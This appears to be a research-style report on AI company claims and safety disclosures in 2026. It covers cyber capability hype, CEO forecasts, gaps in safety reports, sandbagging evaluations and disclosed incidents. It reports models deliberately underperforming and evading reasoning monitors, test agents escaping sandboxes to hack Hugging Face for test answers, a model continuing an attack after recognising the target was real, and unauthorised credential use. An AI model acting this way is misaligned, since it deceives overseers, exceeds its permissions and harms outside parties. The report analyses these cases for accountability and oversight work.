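In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but initially gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software, because it considered the model too good at hacking to release widely. The company said the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. Officials in several countries met with banks to assess the danger. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that by 20 May these fears looked overstated. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests that suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as powerful.

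In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's claim of "a leap" in two skills, finding software flaws and exploiting them. The review assessed each skill separately.

The evidence supported the claim about exploiting flaws. On about 15 benchmarks combined, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who saw no difference between the two models had often looked at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both scored near the maximum.

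One of the benchmarks that contributed most to this result was Anthropic's own. But the British government's AI Security Institute also found a clear improvement. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes the model as "a step up over previous frontier models". The model completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it before.

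The claim about finding flaws is harder to judge. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations were searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws matter.

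Anthropic's count of thousands of flaws can therefore be correct but misleading, for the same reason that the scores in a launch post can be. To interpret the count, readers would need to know how many flaws the previous model would have found with the same effort.

### The CRISPR-like discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unknown enzyme system in viruses. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

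Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Nobody in this dispute denies that the agents found something real. If Anthropic's account is right, the agents independently reached a result that specialists had reached first, which would still be impressive. If Mestre is right about the guidance, Anthropic gave the model credit for decisions that people made. The agents' instructions and logs could probably settle the question. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing such logs and recording every human intervention, because otherwise a headline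 can exaggerate how much an agent did by itself.

### Forecasts by company heads

Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, so a leader can exaggerate more freely about the future than about a model on sale. The table covers well-known forecasts by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each forecast specified an ability and a date or period, and by December 2026 either that time had passed or AI had gained the ability. The table leaves out Elon Musk's promises about Tesla's cars.

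| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, March 2021 | Programs will read legal documents and give medical advice within five years | Right, and early: people used ChatGPT for both by 2023 |
| Altman, same essay | AI will make new scientific discoveries, but only in the decades after the next one | Too cautious: AI systems proved long-standing mathematical conjectures in 2026 |
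| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, August 2023 | In two or three years, a model could seem like a well-educated person for an hour of conversation | Right |
| Musk, xAI, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Amodei, November 2024 | Models will probably score 90% on SWE-bench in another year | Too optimistic: about 81% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, January 2025 | AI will probably work like a mid-level engineer in 2025 | Unclear: coding agents became common but still needed supervision |
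| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, January 2025 | Drugs designed by Isomorphic Labs, which he also runs, will hopefully be in clinical trials by the end of the year | Too optimistic: a year later he was aiming for the end of 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Too optimistic for the software industry |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out new insights will probably arrive in 2026 | Right |

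Four of the nine forecasts were too optimistic, three were right, one was too cautious and one is unclear. These counts don't measure how accurate these men usually are, because people remember bold forecasts better than dull ones and two of the nine come from the same essay. The four that were too optimistic all had deadlines less than two years away. In the two longest-range forecasts, both from 2021, Altman predicted that the abilities would arrive later than they did.

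Some of the forecasts missed by only a little. Amodei forecast a score of 90% on SWE-bench when models scored about 50%. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, which is more than three-quarters of the predicted gain. Musk's forecast was further off. In May 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still described agents as unreliable at using a computer by looking at the screen, which most office workers do all day.

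Several of the forecasts are hard to score because their wording is vague. There is no agreed test for whether a model works like a mid-level engineer or talks like a well-educated person. When Amodei made his forecast in March 2025, he did not specify whose code he meant, and that autumn he said it had come true for many teams at Anthropic. He may have meant this from the start, but interpreting a forecast more narrowly can also make a failed one seem correct.

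### How fast capabilities have advanced

AI capabilities have advanced very fast, and faster since 2024. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the best models improved by about 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by about 0.69 a year after that. The researchers also converted their scale into the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. By this conversion, the average pace of 0.55 units a year means that models can complete tasks about 7.6 times as long each year, so the length doubles every four or five months.

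Independent forecasters have underestimated this pace too. Ho's team found that extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

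Agents can also finish large pieces of real work. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment, costing about $20,000, in which Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that could handle the core of the Linux operating system. Their own agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, nearly all of it spent checking whether Apple had approved the app. People had to step in once, after the agent made the avoidable mistake of losing track of where it had stored some login details. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers.

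Fast progress makes mild exaggeration harder to catch. If a company claims an ability three months too early, its next model may well have it by the time anyone tests the claim.

Checking a company's claims against academic papers can make an honest company look dishonest, because academic research often lags behind the newest models. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best one available when the researchers ran their tests. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points. Most papers don't say when the tests were run, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. About half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general,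 so someone who checks a claim about a company's newest model against such a paper may be reading about the failures of a much older one.

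## Do the safety reports published with AI models understate risk?

The safety reports that AI companies publish with their models often leave out facts that readers need to judge the danger. Outsiders have found fewer cases in which a report made a model look less capable of harm than it was, and most of those come from weak tests. Companies want high scores in a launch post, but a low score on a dangerous ability looks good in a safety report, so a careless test can help the company.

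A safety report understates risk when it leads readers to believe that the danger is smaller than the evidence suggests. An omission can do this. For example, a model's score of 40% on a virology test sounds poor if the report doesn't mention that virologists average 22%. But a company that doesn't disclose how much electricity it used to train a model hasn't made the model look any safer.

### Late and missing reports

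Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. A short model card followed in mid-April. Reed and colleagues date the fuller report to 27 June, about three months after the public could first use the model. Google explained the delay by saying that it publishes documentation when a model leaves the experimental stage. But the experimental label did not limit what the public could do with the model, so waiting made less sense than it would for a model that only a few testers can use.

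Meta published a model card for Llama 4 in April 2025 but no full technical report like the one it wrote for Llama 3. The card named some severe risks that Meta had considered, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and gave Meta's conclusions without the scores behind them. The missing scores matter more for Llama than for most models because people can download it, and Meta can't take it back if its conclusions prove wrong. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish its model card until August.

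A later case may be more serious than a delay. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. The Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, asked Google whether it had published any. Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that extra tests had confirmed it was safe to launch.

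A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update. If so, Google pointed people to the safety results of a weaker model for seven days, which would be an understatement of risk as well as an omission. But the evidence is circumstantial and comes from a group that campaigns against the companies' conduct.

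### Missing results and methods

Reports that appear on time can also have large gaps. Reed and colleagues compared three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of what companies should disclose about tests for chemical and biological danger. These were the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 items the researchers summarised, 16 were at least partly covered by one or more reports, but only eight were fully covered by any report. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how testers elicited the model's capabilities, or a concrete result that would have changed the company's conclusion.

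The three companies' best practices combined look much better than any single report. OpenAI covered 11 of 20 relevant STREAM items for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic covered at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. STREAM did not exist when the companies wrote these reports, so a low count doesn't mean that a company broke a promise. Some items also matter far more than others. Leaving out how well human experts do can change what a reader concludes, which is more serious than leaving out how many people marked the answers.

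Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests, but not with human experts. Its report showed a modest improvement on each test. When Reed's team added the experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, because the model took an easier version of the test than the experts did. Even so, readers would get a very different impression from learning that Gemini scored about as well as experts than from learning that it scored slightly better than the previous Gemini.

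Anthropic's report on Claude 4 contains a smaller example. The company tested its models' hacking ability on three simulated networks. It reported that Claude Opus 4 had generally done better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three, but didn't give the new scores. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, pointed out that Sonnet 3.7 had already succeeded on two of the three (*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, AI Lab Watch, June 2025). Opus 4 must therefore have done very well on a test that Anthropic called a key indicator of catastrophic risk.

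Readers also rarely get enough detail to repeat a test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on benchmarks of all kinds. At least one basic setting, such as the prompt or the limit on answer length, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none. The database relies partly on automatic collection, so it may miss settings that a company gives deep in a long document. But outsiders can't easily make up for the gaps by running the tests themselves, and only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.

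### Are companies disclosing less than they did?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of disclosure, suggests that companies are disclosing less, though the decline is much smaller than its average scores imply. The index gives each company up to 100 points, one for each item of information the company discloses about its main model and its own practices. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025 (given as 40 in the abstract of the 2025 paper).

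*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) changed both its questions and the companies it scored. The team raised the standard for several items and added new ones, for example on how companies acquire data (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and these four averaged only 21.5.

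Without the newcomers, the 2025 average is about 49. The same nine companies averaged about 55 in 2024, so the like-for-like fall was about 6 points instead of 17. The harder questions could also explain some of that fall. IBM and Writer improved a lot, while the best-known AI companies got worse. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29.

In 2024 the researchers began asking each company for a report on its own practices, and companies used these reports to disclose things they had never published. In 2025 only 30% of the companies they approached agreed to write one, down from 74%. Anthropic was among those that stopped, so the researchers had to gather its information themselves and may have missed some. Declining also made Anthropic less transparent, but it doesn't mean that its published safety reports got worse.

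The index is a poor measure of whether reports understate risk. About a third of the points concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and energy. A company could gain 20 points by describing its training data and still leave readers with the wrong idea of how dangerous its model is. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish tests of their models' abilities and risks, but are weaker at explaining the methods, letting outsiders take part and making the results reproducible.

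### Scores without an argument

AI companies need to explain why a model's scores support their safety claims. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually published the scores and the conclusion without this explanation. OpenAI's report on o3 is an example.

OpenAI concluded that o3 had not reached the company's High threshold in biology, the point at which a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The company reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them. It did so well on the other test that OpenAI said the test was close to its useful limit.

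These results don't show that o3 was dangerous, since a model can answer written questions about laboratory work without being able to guide a beginner through months of it. OpenAI may have reasoned this way. But the results don't show that o3 was safe either, because a test can rule out danger only if any dangerous model would do well on it and the model being tested does badly. o3 did well, so OpenAI's conclusion must have rested on something else. OpenAI did not explain what that was, or what result would have changed its mind.

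This omission probably didn't understate the risk by much. OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of crossing the threshold, so readers of the report should not have concluded that o3 was harmless. Three months later, as a precaution, the company began treating a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

Anthropic's case for Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar gap. The company repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but a less capable model could still be dangerous. Anthropic had also decided while testing Sonnet 3.7 that one set of biology questions had become too easy to be useful for ruling out danger. It used the questions again in the Claude 4 report without mentioning this.

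GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it needed these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that Codex couldn't do this, but according to Gallagher, the company also said that it had no robust way to measure the ability. The Midas Project added that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of independent work. If OpenAI was wrong about Codex, its report understated the risk, and its tests could not have revealed the error.

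### The same virology test in four reports

OpenAI explained its reasoning much better in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For each test of whether Astra had reached the High capability level in biology, OpenAI gave the score that would count as a warning. Three of these scores are what an expert at about the 80th percentile would get, and the one for tacit knowledge comes from the experts' most common answers. Because Astra refuses some questions about dangerous biology, OpenAI also gave the score Astra would get if every refusal counted as correct.

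| Test | Warning score | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed the warning score on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High. A reader can follow this argument and disagree with it, for example by objecting that the refusals determined the tacit knowledge result.

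OpenAI gave weaker grounds for its more reassuring conclusion, that Astra had not reached Critical in biology. It had retired two older tests and added three new ones, in which a model predicts things like which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells. Astra scored well below the warning scores on all three. But OpenAI admitted that the warning scores were difficult to set, and it based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts. If they are too high, Astra is closer to Critical than its results suggest.

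The virology test appears in every report that Reed's team studied, so it allows a direct comparison. The harder version requires every correct answer.

| Report | Version used | Human experts' scores given? | Score that would signal danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 (April 2025) | Easier | Yes | Not explained |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 (May 2025) | Harder | Yes | Thresholds for many tests, mostly unexplained |
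| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Easier | No | Not explained |
| OpenAI, Astra (September 2026) | Harder | Yes | 31% |

OpenAI fixed two of the faults that critics had found in its o3 report. The table doesn't show that OpenAI now reports better than Anthropic or Google, because their reports in the table are more than a year older than Astra's. A longer report isn't necessarily better, either. The warning scores that make the Astra card's biology section useful take up a very small part of the card, which runs to tens of thousands of words.

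Meta's card for Llama 4 had no biology scores to compare. xAI reported a poor honesty score but released the model anyway. In August 2025, xAI published a rule that it would not release a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Gallagher notes that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's own report gave this score, so the company did not omit or understate it. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model made for coding. Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49%, just under the limit.

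### Tests that make a model look weaker than it is

Weak elicitation is the fault most likely to produce a real understatement, because the published score itself is too low. Meta once concluded from hacking tests that a model lacked dangerous abilities. When other researchers repeated some of the tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta was right that the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta would have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous model.

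Anthropic's results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, raise a similar doubt. On part of the test, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 with the older version. The difference between the two testers' scores for that version was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable, but did not explain why.

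The number of attempts matters as well. A model that completes a task one time in ten has about a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research, based on single attempts. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. Allowing several attempts is more realistic for hacking, where an attacker can try ten times and see at once which attempt worked, than for growing a virus, where it may take weeks to learn that the model's advice was wrong.

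Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, and companies publish too little about their elicitation for anyone to tell how typical the examples are. Scores can also be too high, as Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench may have been. OpenAI deliberately produces an upper estimate by counting refusals as correct answers.

Newer models could also do badly on tests on purpose, a problem that better testing may not solve. OpenAI instructed Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. It then told them to avoid being caught. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning spotted nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Astra did not hide its reasoning when OpenAI only mentioned the monitor, and the experiment doesn't show that it underperforms without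 being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret. Astra's low scores in the same card are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they would have been for an older model.

Safety reports can understate risk without anyone being dishonest. A team has reason to check a worrying score but can accept a reassuring one without checking. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept going. He does not believe the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. This pressure comes from the consequences of crossing a capability threshold, so a newly hired chief executive with no earlier decisions to defend would feel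 it too.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

California requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose in May 2026. It covers four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. For most of these risks, the framework sorts models into three tiers of increasing danger.

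In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group had found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 itself or Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework, under which it did rate these models, remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the legal requirements.

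This answer works for two of the four risks. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and it defines Critical almost exactly as the newer framework defines Tier 3. Its High rating in biology and chemistry similarly corresponds to Tier 2. A reader who compares the documents can work out both tiers. The newer framework doesn't define any tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI had none to report.

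The allegation is strongest for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework covers only part of this risk, AI that improves itself, so readers can't infer the missing tier from OpenAI's other ratings. OpenAI did publish much of the evidence. A Tier 2 model can match an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Astra evaded such monitors when told to underperform, but in another experiment, where it was supposed to hide its work on hard maths problems, a monitor always caught it. These results could support either Tier 1 or Tier 2, and the system card doesn't assign one.

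It is less clear than the Midas Project suggests that OpenAI promised to publish a tier. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, which need not include the tier. It says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But it also says it reviews the tiers for each category of risk when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it did so for Astra, it presumably reached a view that it could have published; otherwise, it seems to have skipped a step in its own process.

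OpenAI published results, some of them alarming, but omitted its judgement on loss of control. The card's summary presents Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, so the card would understate the risk if OpenAI's staff had privately put the model in a high tier, but there is no public evidence that they did.

California makes a stronger accusation in a lawsuit against OpenAI over deceptive safety claims, which Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported in November. In July, experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but had ignored or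 missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents were getting out. OpenAI has also admitted to the state, according to the complaint, that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

If the state proves this, OpenAI understated a risk rather than just omitting information. The complaint gives only one side, though, and "ignored" and "missed" describe different failures. OpenAI would have known its assurances were doubtful if it ignored the signs, but it may have believed them if it missed the signs. The state says that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Fuller internal records could show whether the company ignored or missed the signs, and what its leaders had heard when they gave the assurances.

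## Do AI companies publish bad news when it is costly to them?

AI companies sometimes publish bad news that hurts them. OpenAI and Anthropic did so several times in the summer of 2026, and these disclosures are the best evidence against the idea that leaders who have staked their firms on AI will hide its dangers. But Anthropic also dropped a promise to pause before it had ever forced the company to do so, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers for reasons still in dispute.

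| Bad news | When it happened | When the company knew | When it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face | From 11 July, after warning signs in May | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's test models broke into the systems of three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity | Tests in early August | 6 August | 7 August, confirmed on 1 September |
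| No AI company can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to OpenAI's chief scientist | No single event | Not stated | 6 September |

### The July incidents

OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. Its staff connected it to the attack on 20 July, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

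The disclosure was quick, but OpenAI had little choice. The public already knew about the attack, and Hugging Face, the victim, was reconstructing it from the traces. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face might still have worked out whose models were responsible.

OpenAI's fuller account, published on 26 August, is better evidence of candour than its July post because it was more embarrassing. The July post had stressed how advanced the attack was and said that OpenAI's security team had found the activity internally. The August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), added that an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand the significance of these signs, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's software for monitoring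 written reasoning wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own report on the same day. This gave OpenAI an extra reason to be thorough, although it had invited both groups to investigate. OpenAI also locked away the research model most responsible for the attack and paused some of its training for two weeks. It did not restart its largest training run until 28 August. OpenAI says the delays were costly but gives no figure.

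Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence because nobody outside the company seems to have noticed anything. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. It stopped all such tests on the first day of the search, notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not detected the intrusions.

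A purely self-interested company might still have published. Suppose disclosing an incident costs $10 million in lost business and legal trouble, and being found out after keeping quiet costs $50 million. Keeping quiet is then cheaper on average only if the chance of being found out is below 20%. OpenAI's chance was surely higher than that, because Hugging Face was already investigating. Anthropic's was lower, but its testing partner, some of its staff and the organisations it had warned all knew. OpenAI's announcement had also made it less damaging for Anthropic to confess, since the second company to do so attracts less attention than the first.

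This calculation better explains why a company would publish problems it has found than why it would look for them. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by not searching old records, and few people would have known it had a choice. A leader who wanted to protect a belief in the company's safety could easily have done so this way.

Anthropic described its findings favourably. It called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet although the models had been told they were not. It listed several ways its incidents were less serious than OpenAI's, and pointed out that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real. But the same post reported that an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked out that it was attacking a real company and carried on in all four of its runs. Another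 model, Mythos 5, briefly reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A month later OpenAI's chief scientist cited an unnamed rival's model, apparently Mythos 5, as a likely example of an AI bending good principles to reach a goal, so he evidently thought the incident was more than a setup error.

Companies do not find every incident themselves. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had also caught GPT-5.6 Sol using outside services without permission on 28 July, which OpenAI later described in a post on tests run by other organisations. In an update that same day, OpenAI said it had found "a small number of cases" of its models using other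 people's exposed login details, none as serious as the Hugging Face incident. That update would probably not have led a reader to expect the figure of more than 80 in California's lawsuit, though the two may refer to different things.

### The Astra rating and the call to slow down

Based on tests from the previous few days and the opinions of experts, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day, citing transparency. The system card would have included the rating at launch anyway, so the announcement brought the news forward by about four weeks.

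OpenAI reported that in further tests, experts watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turn them into working attacks. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and added monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

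The rating made the product worse for ordinary customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. This would be a nuisance for a customer who had left an agent running on a long task.

But OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating and 27 days after first raising the possibility. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to launch despite the rating. We can't tell how long the rating delayed the launch, since some work on Astra had already stopped because of the Hugging Face incident.

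Three days after the launch, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on its website. Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety rules. He wrote under his own name and largely in the first person, so the essay does not amount to a company decision, although it says that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary.

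Pachocki named no single event that prompted him. His main evidence came from OpenAI's tests, which showed that the company's ability to rely on monitoring a model's reasoning was "progressively diminishing", partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. This monitoring is OpenAI's main method of checking whether its models are aligned, so the result was bad news. He also defended continued progress, arguing that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to protect itself from dangerous AI.

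OpenAI's actions around that time were mixed. It had restarted its largest training run nine days before the essay appeared. On the day of the essay, it also announced that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). In November, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits based on a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

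A limit on all companies hurts each one much less than slowing down alone, because its rivals can't use the time to overtake it. This also applies to "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asked government in late July to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among its signatories. A leader can sincerely support such a limit and still lose nothing by asking for it. The two-week pause in training is better evidence, because OpenAI accepted the disadvantage of slowing down while its competitors kept working.

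### Do warnings advertise a model's power?

Sceptics often dismiss the AI industry's warnings as hype. The policy researcher Miles Brundage complained of this when he left OpenAI in 2024, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). These sceptics think a company that calls its model dangerous is telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. If that were the purpose, we would expect the warnings to come near product launches, to concern models the company sells, and to focus on what those models can do while saying little about the company's mistakes.

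The Astra rating fits this description best. The final rating came two days before the launch, and OpenAI used the same perfect hacking score in both its warning and its sales material. Some of the bad news was about the older model, which gave customers a reason to upgrade. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. That week, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's leaders were also talking openly about the arrival of AGI. The timing of Pachocki's essay fits too, but he warns in it that OpenAI is losing its ability to check on its product, which a company would be unlikely to advertise.

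OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face partly fits the view that such disclosures are marketing, since it described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. The August account fits that view poorly because it described missed warnings and a monitor that nobody had switched on, and the model most responsible was one that OpenAI never meant to sell.

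Anthropic's incidents fit the advertising view worst. Its models got in through weak passwords and other basic methods, which doesn't prove unusual power, and the cause was a mistake in setting up the tests. A defender of the view could reply that Anthropic was advertising its honesty instead, and Anthropic's comparison with OpenAI gives that reply some support. But if admitting power and admitting incompetence both count as advertising, no disclosure could be evidence against the view.

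The disclosures also brought political trouble. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the first one by calling for mandatory safety tests. On the day of Astra's launch, the sponsors of three state AI laws called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging deceptive safety claims. Regulation may do less harm than it seems to a company that is asking for it, but OpenAI would not have wanted the lawsuit.

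A warning can benefit a company and still be true. Anthropic may have gained publicity from what it said about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws, but outside tests supported much of it. A company's motive is more useful for predicting what it will leave out than for judging whether its warnings are true. If warnings help sell models, leaders have a reason to exaggerate how dangerous their models are, which is the opposite of what escalation theory predicts. They would still have a reason to hide failures that make a model look weak or the company look careless.

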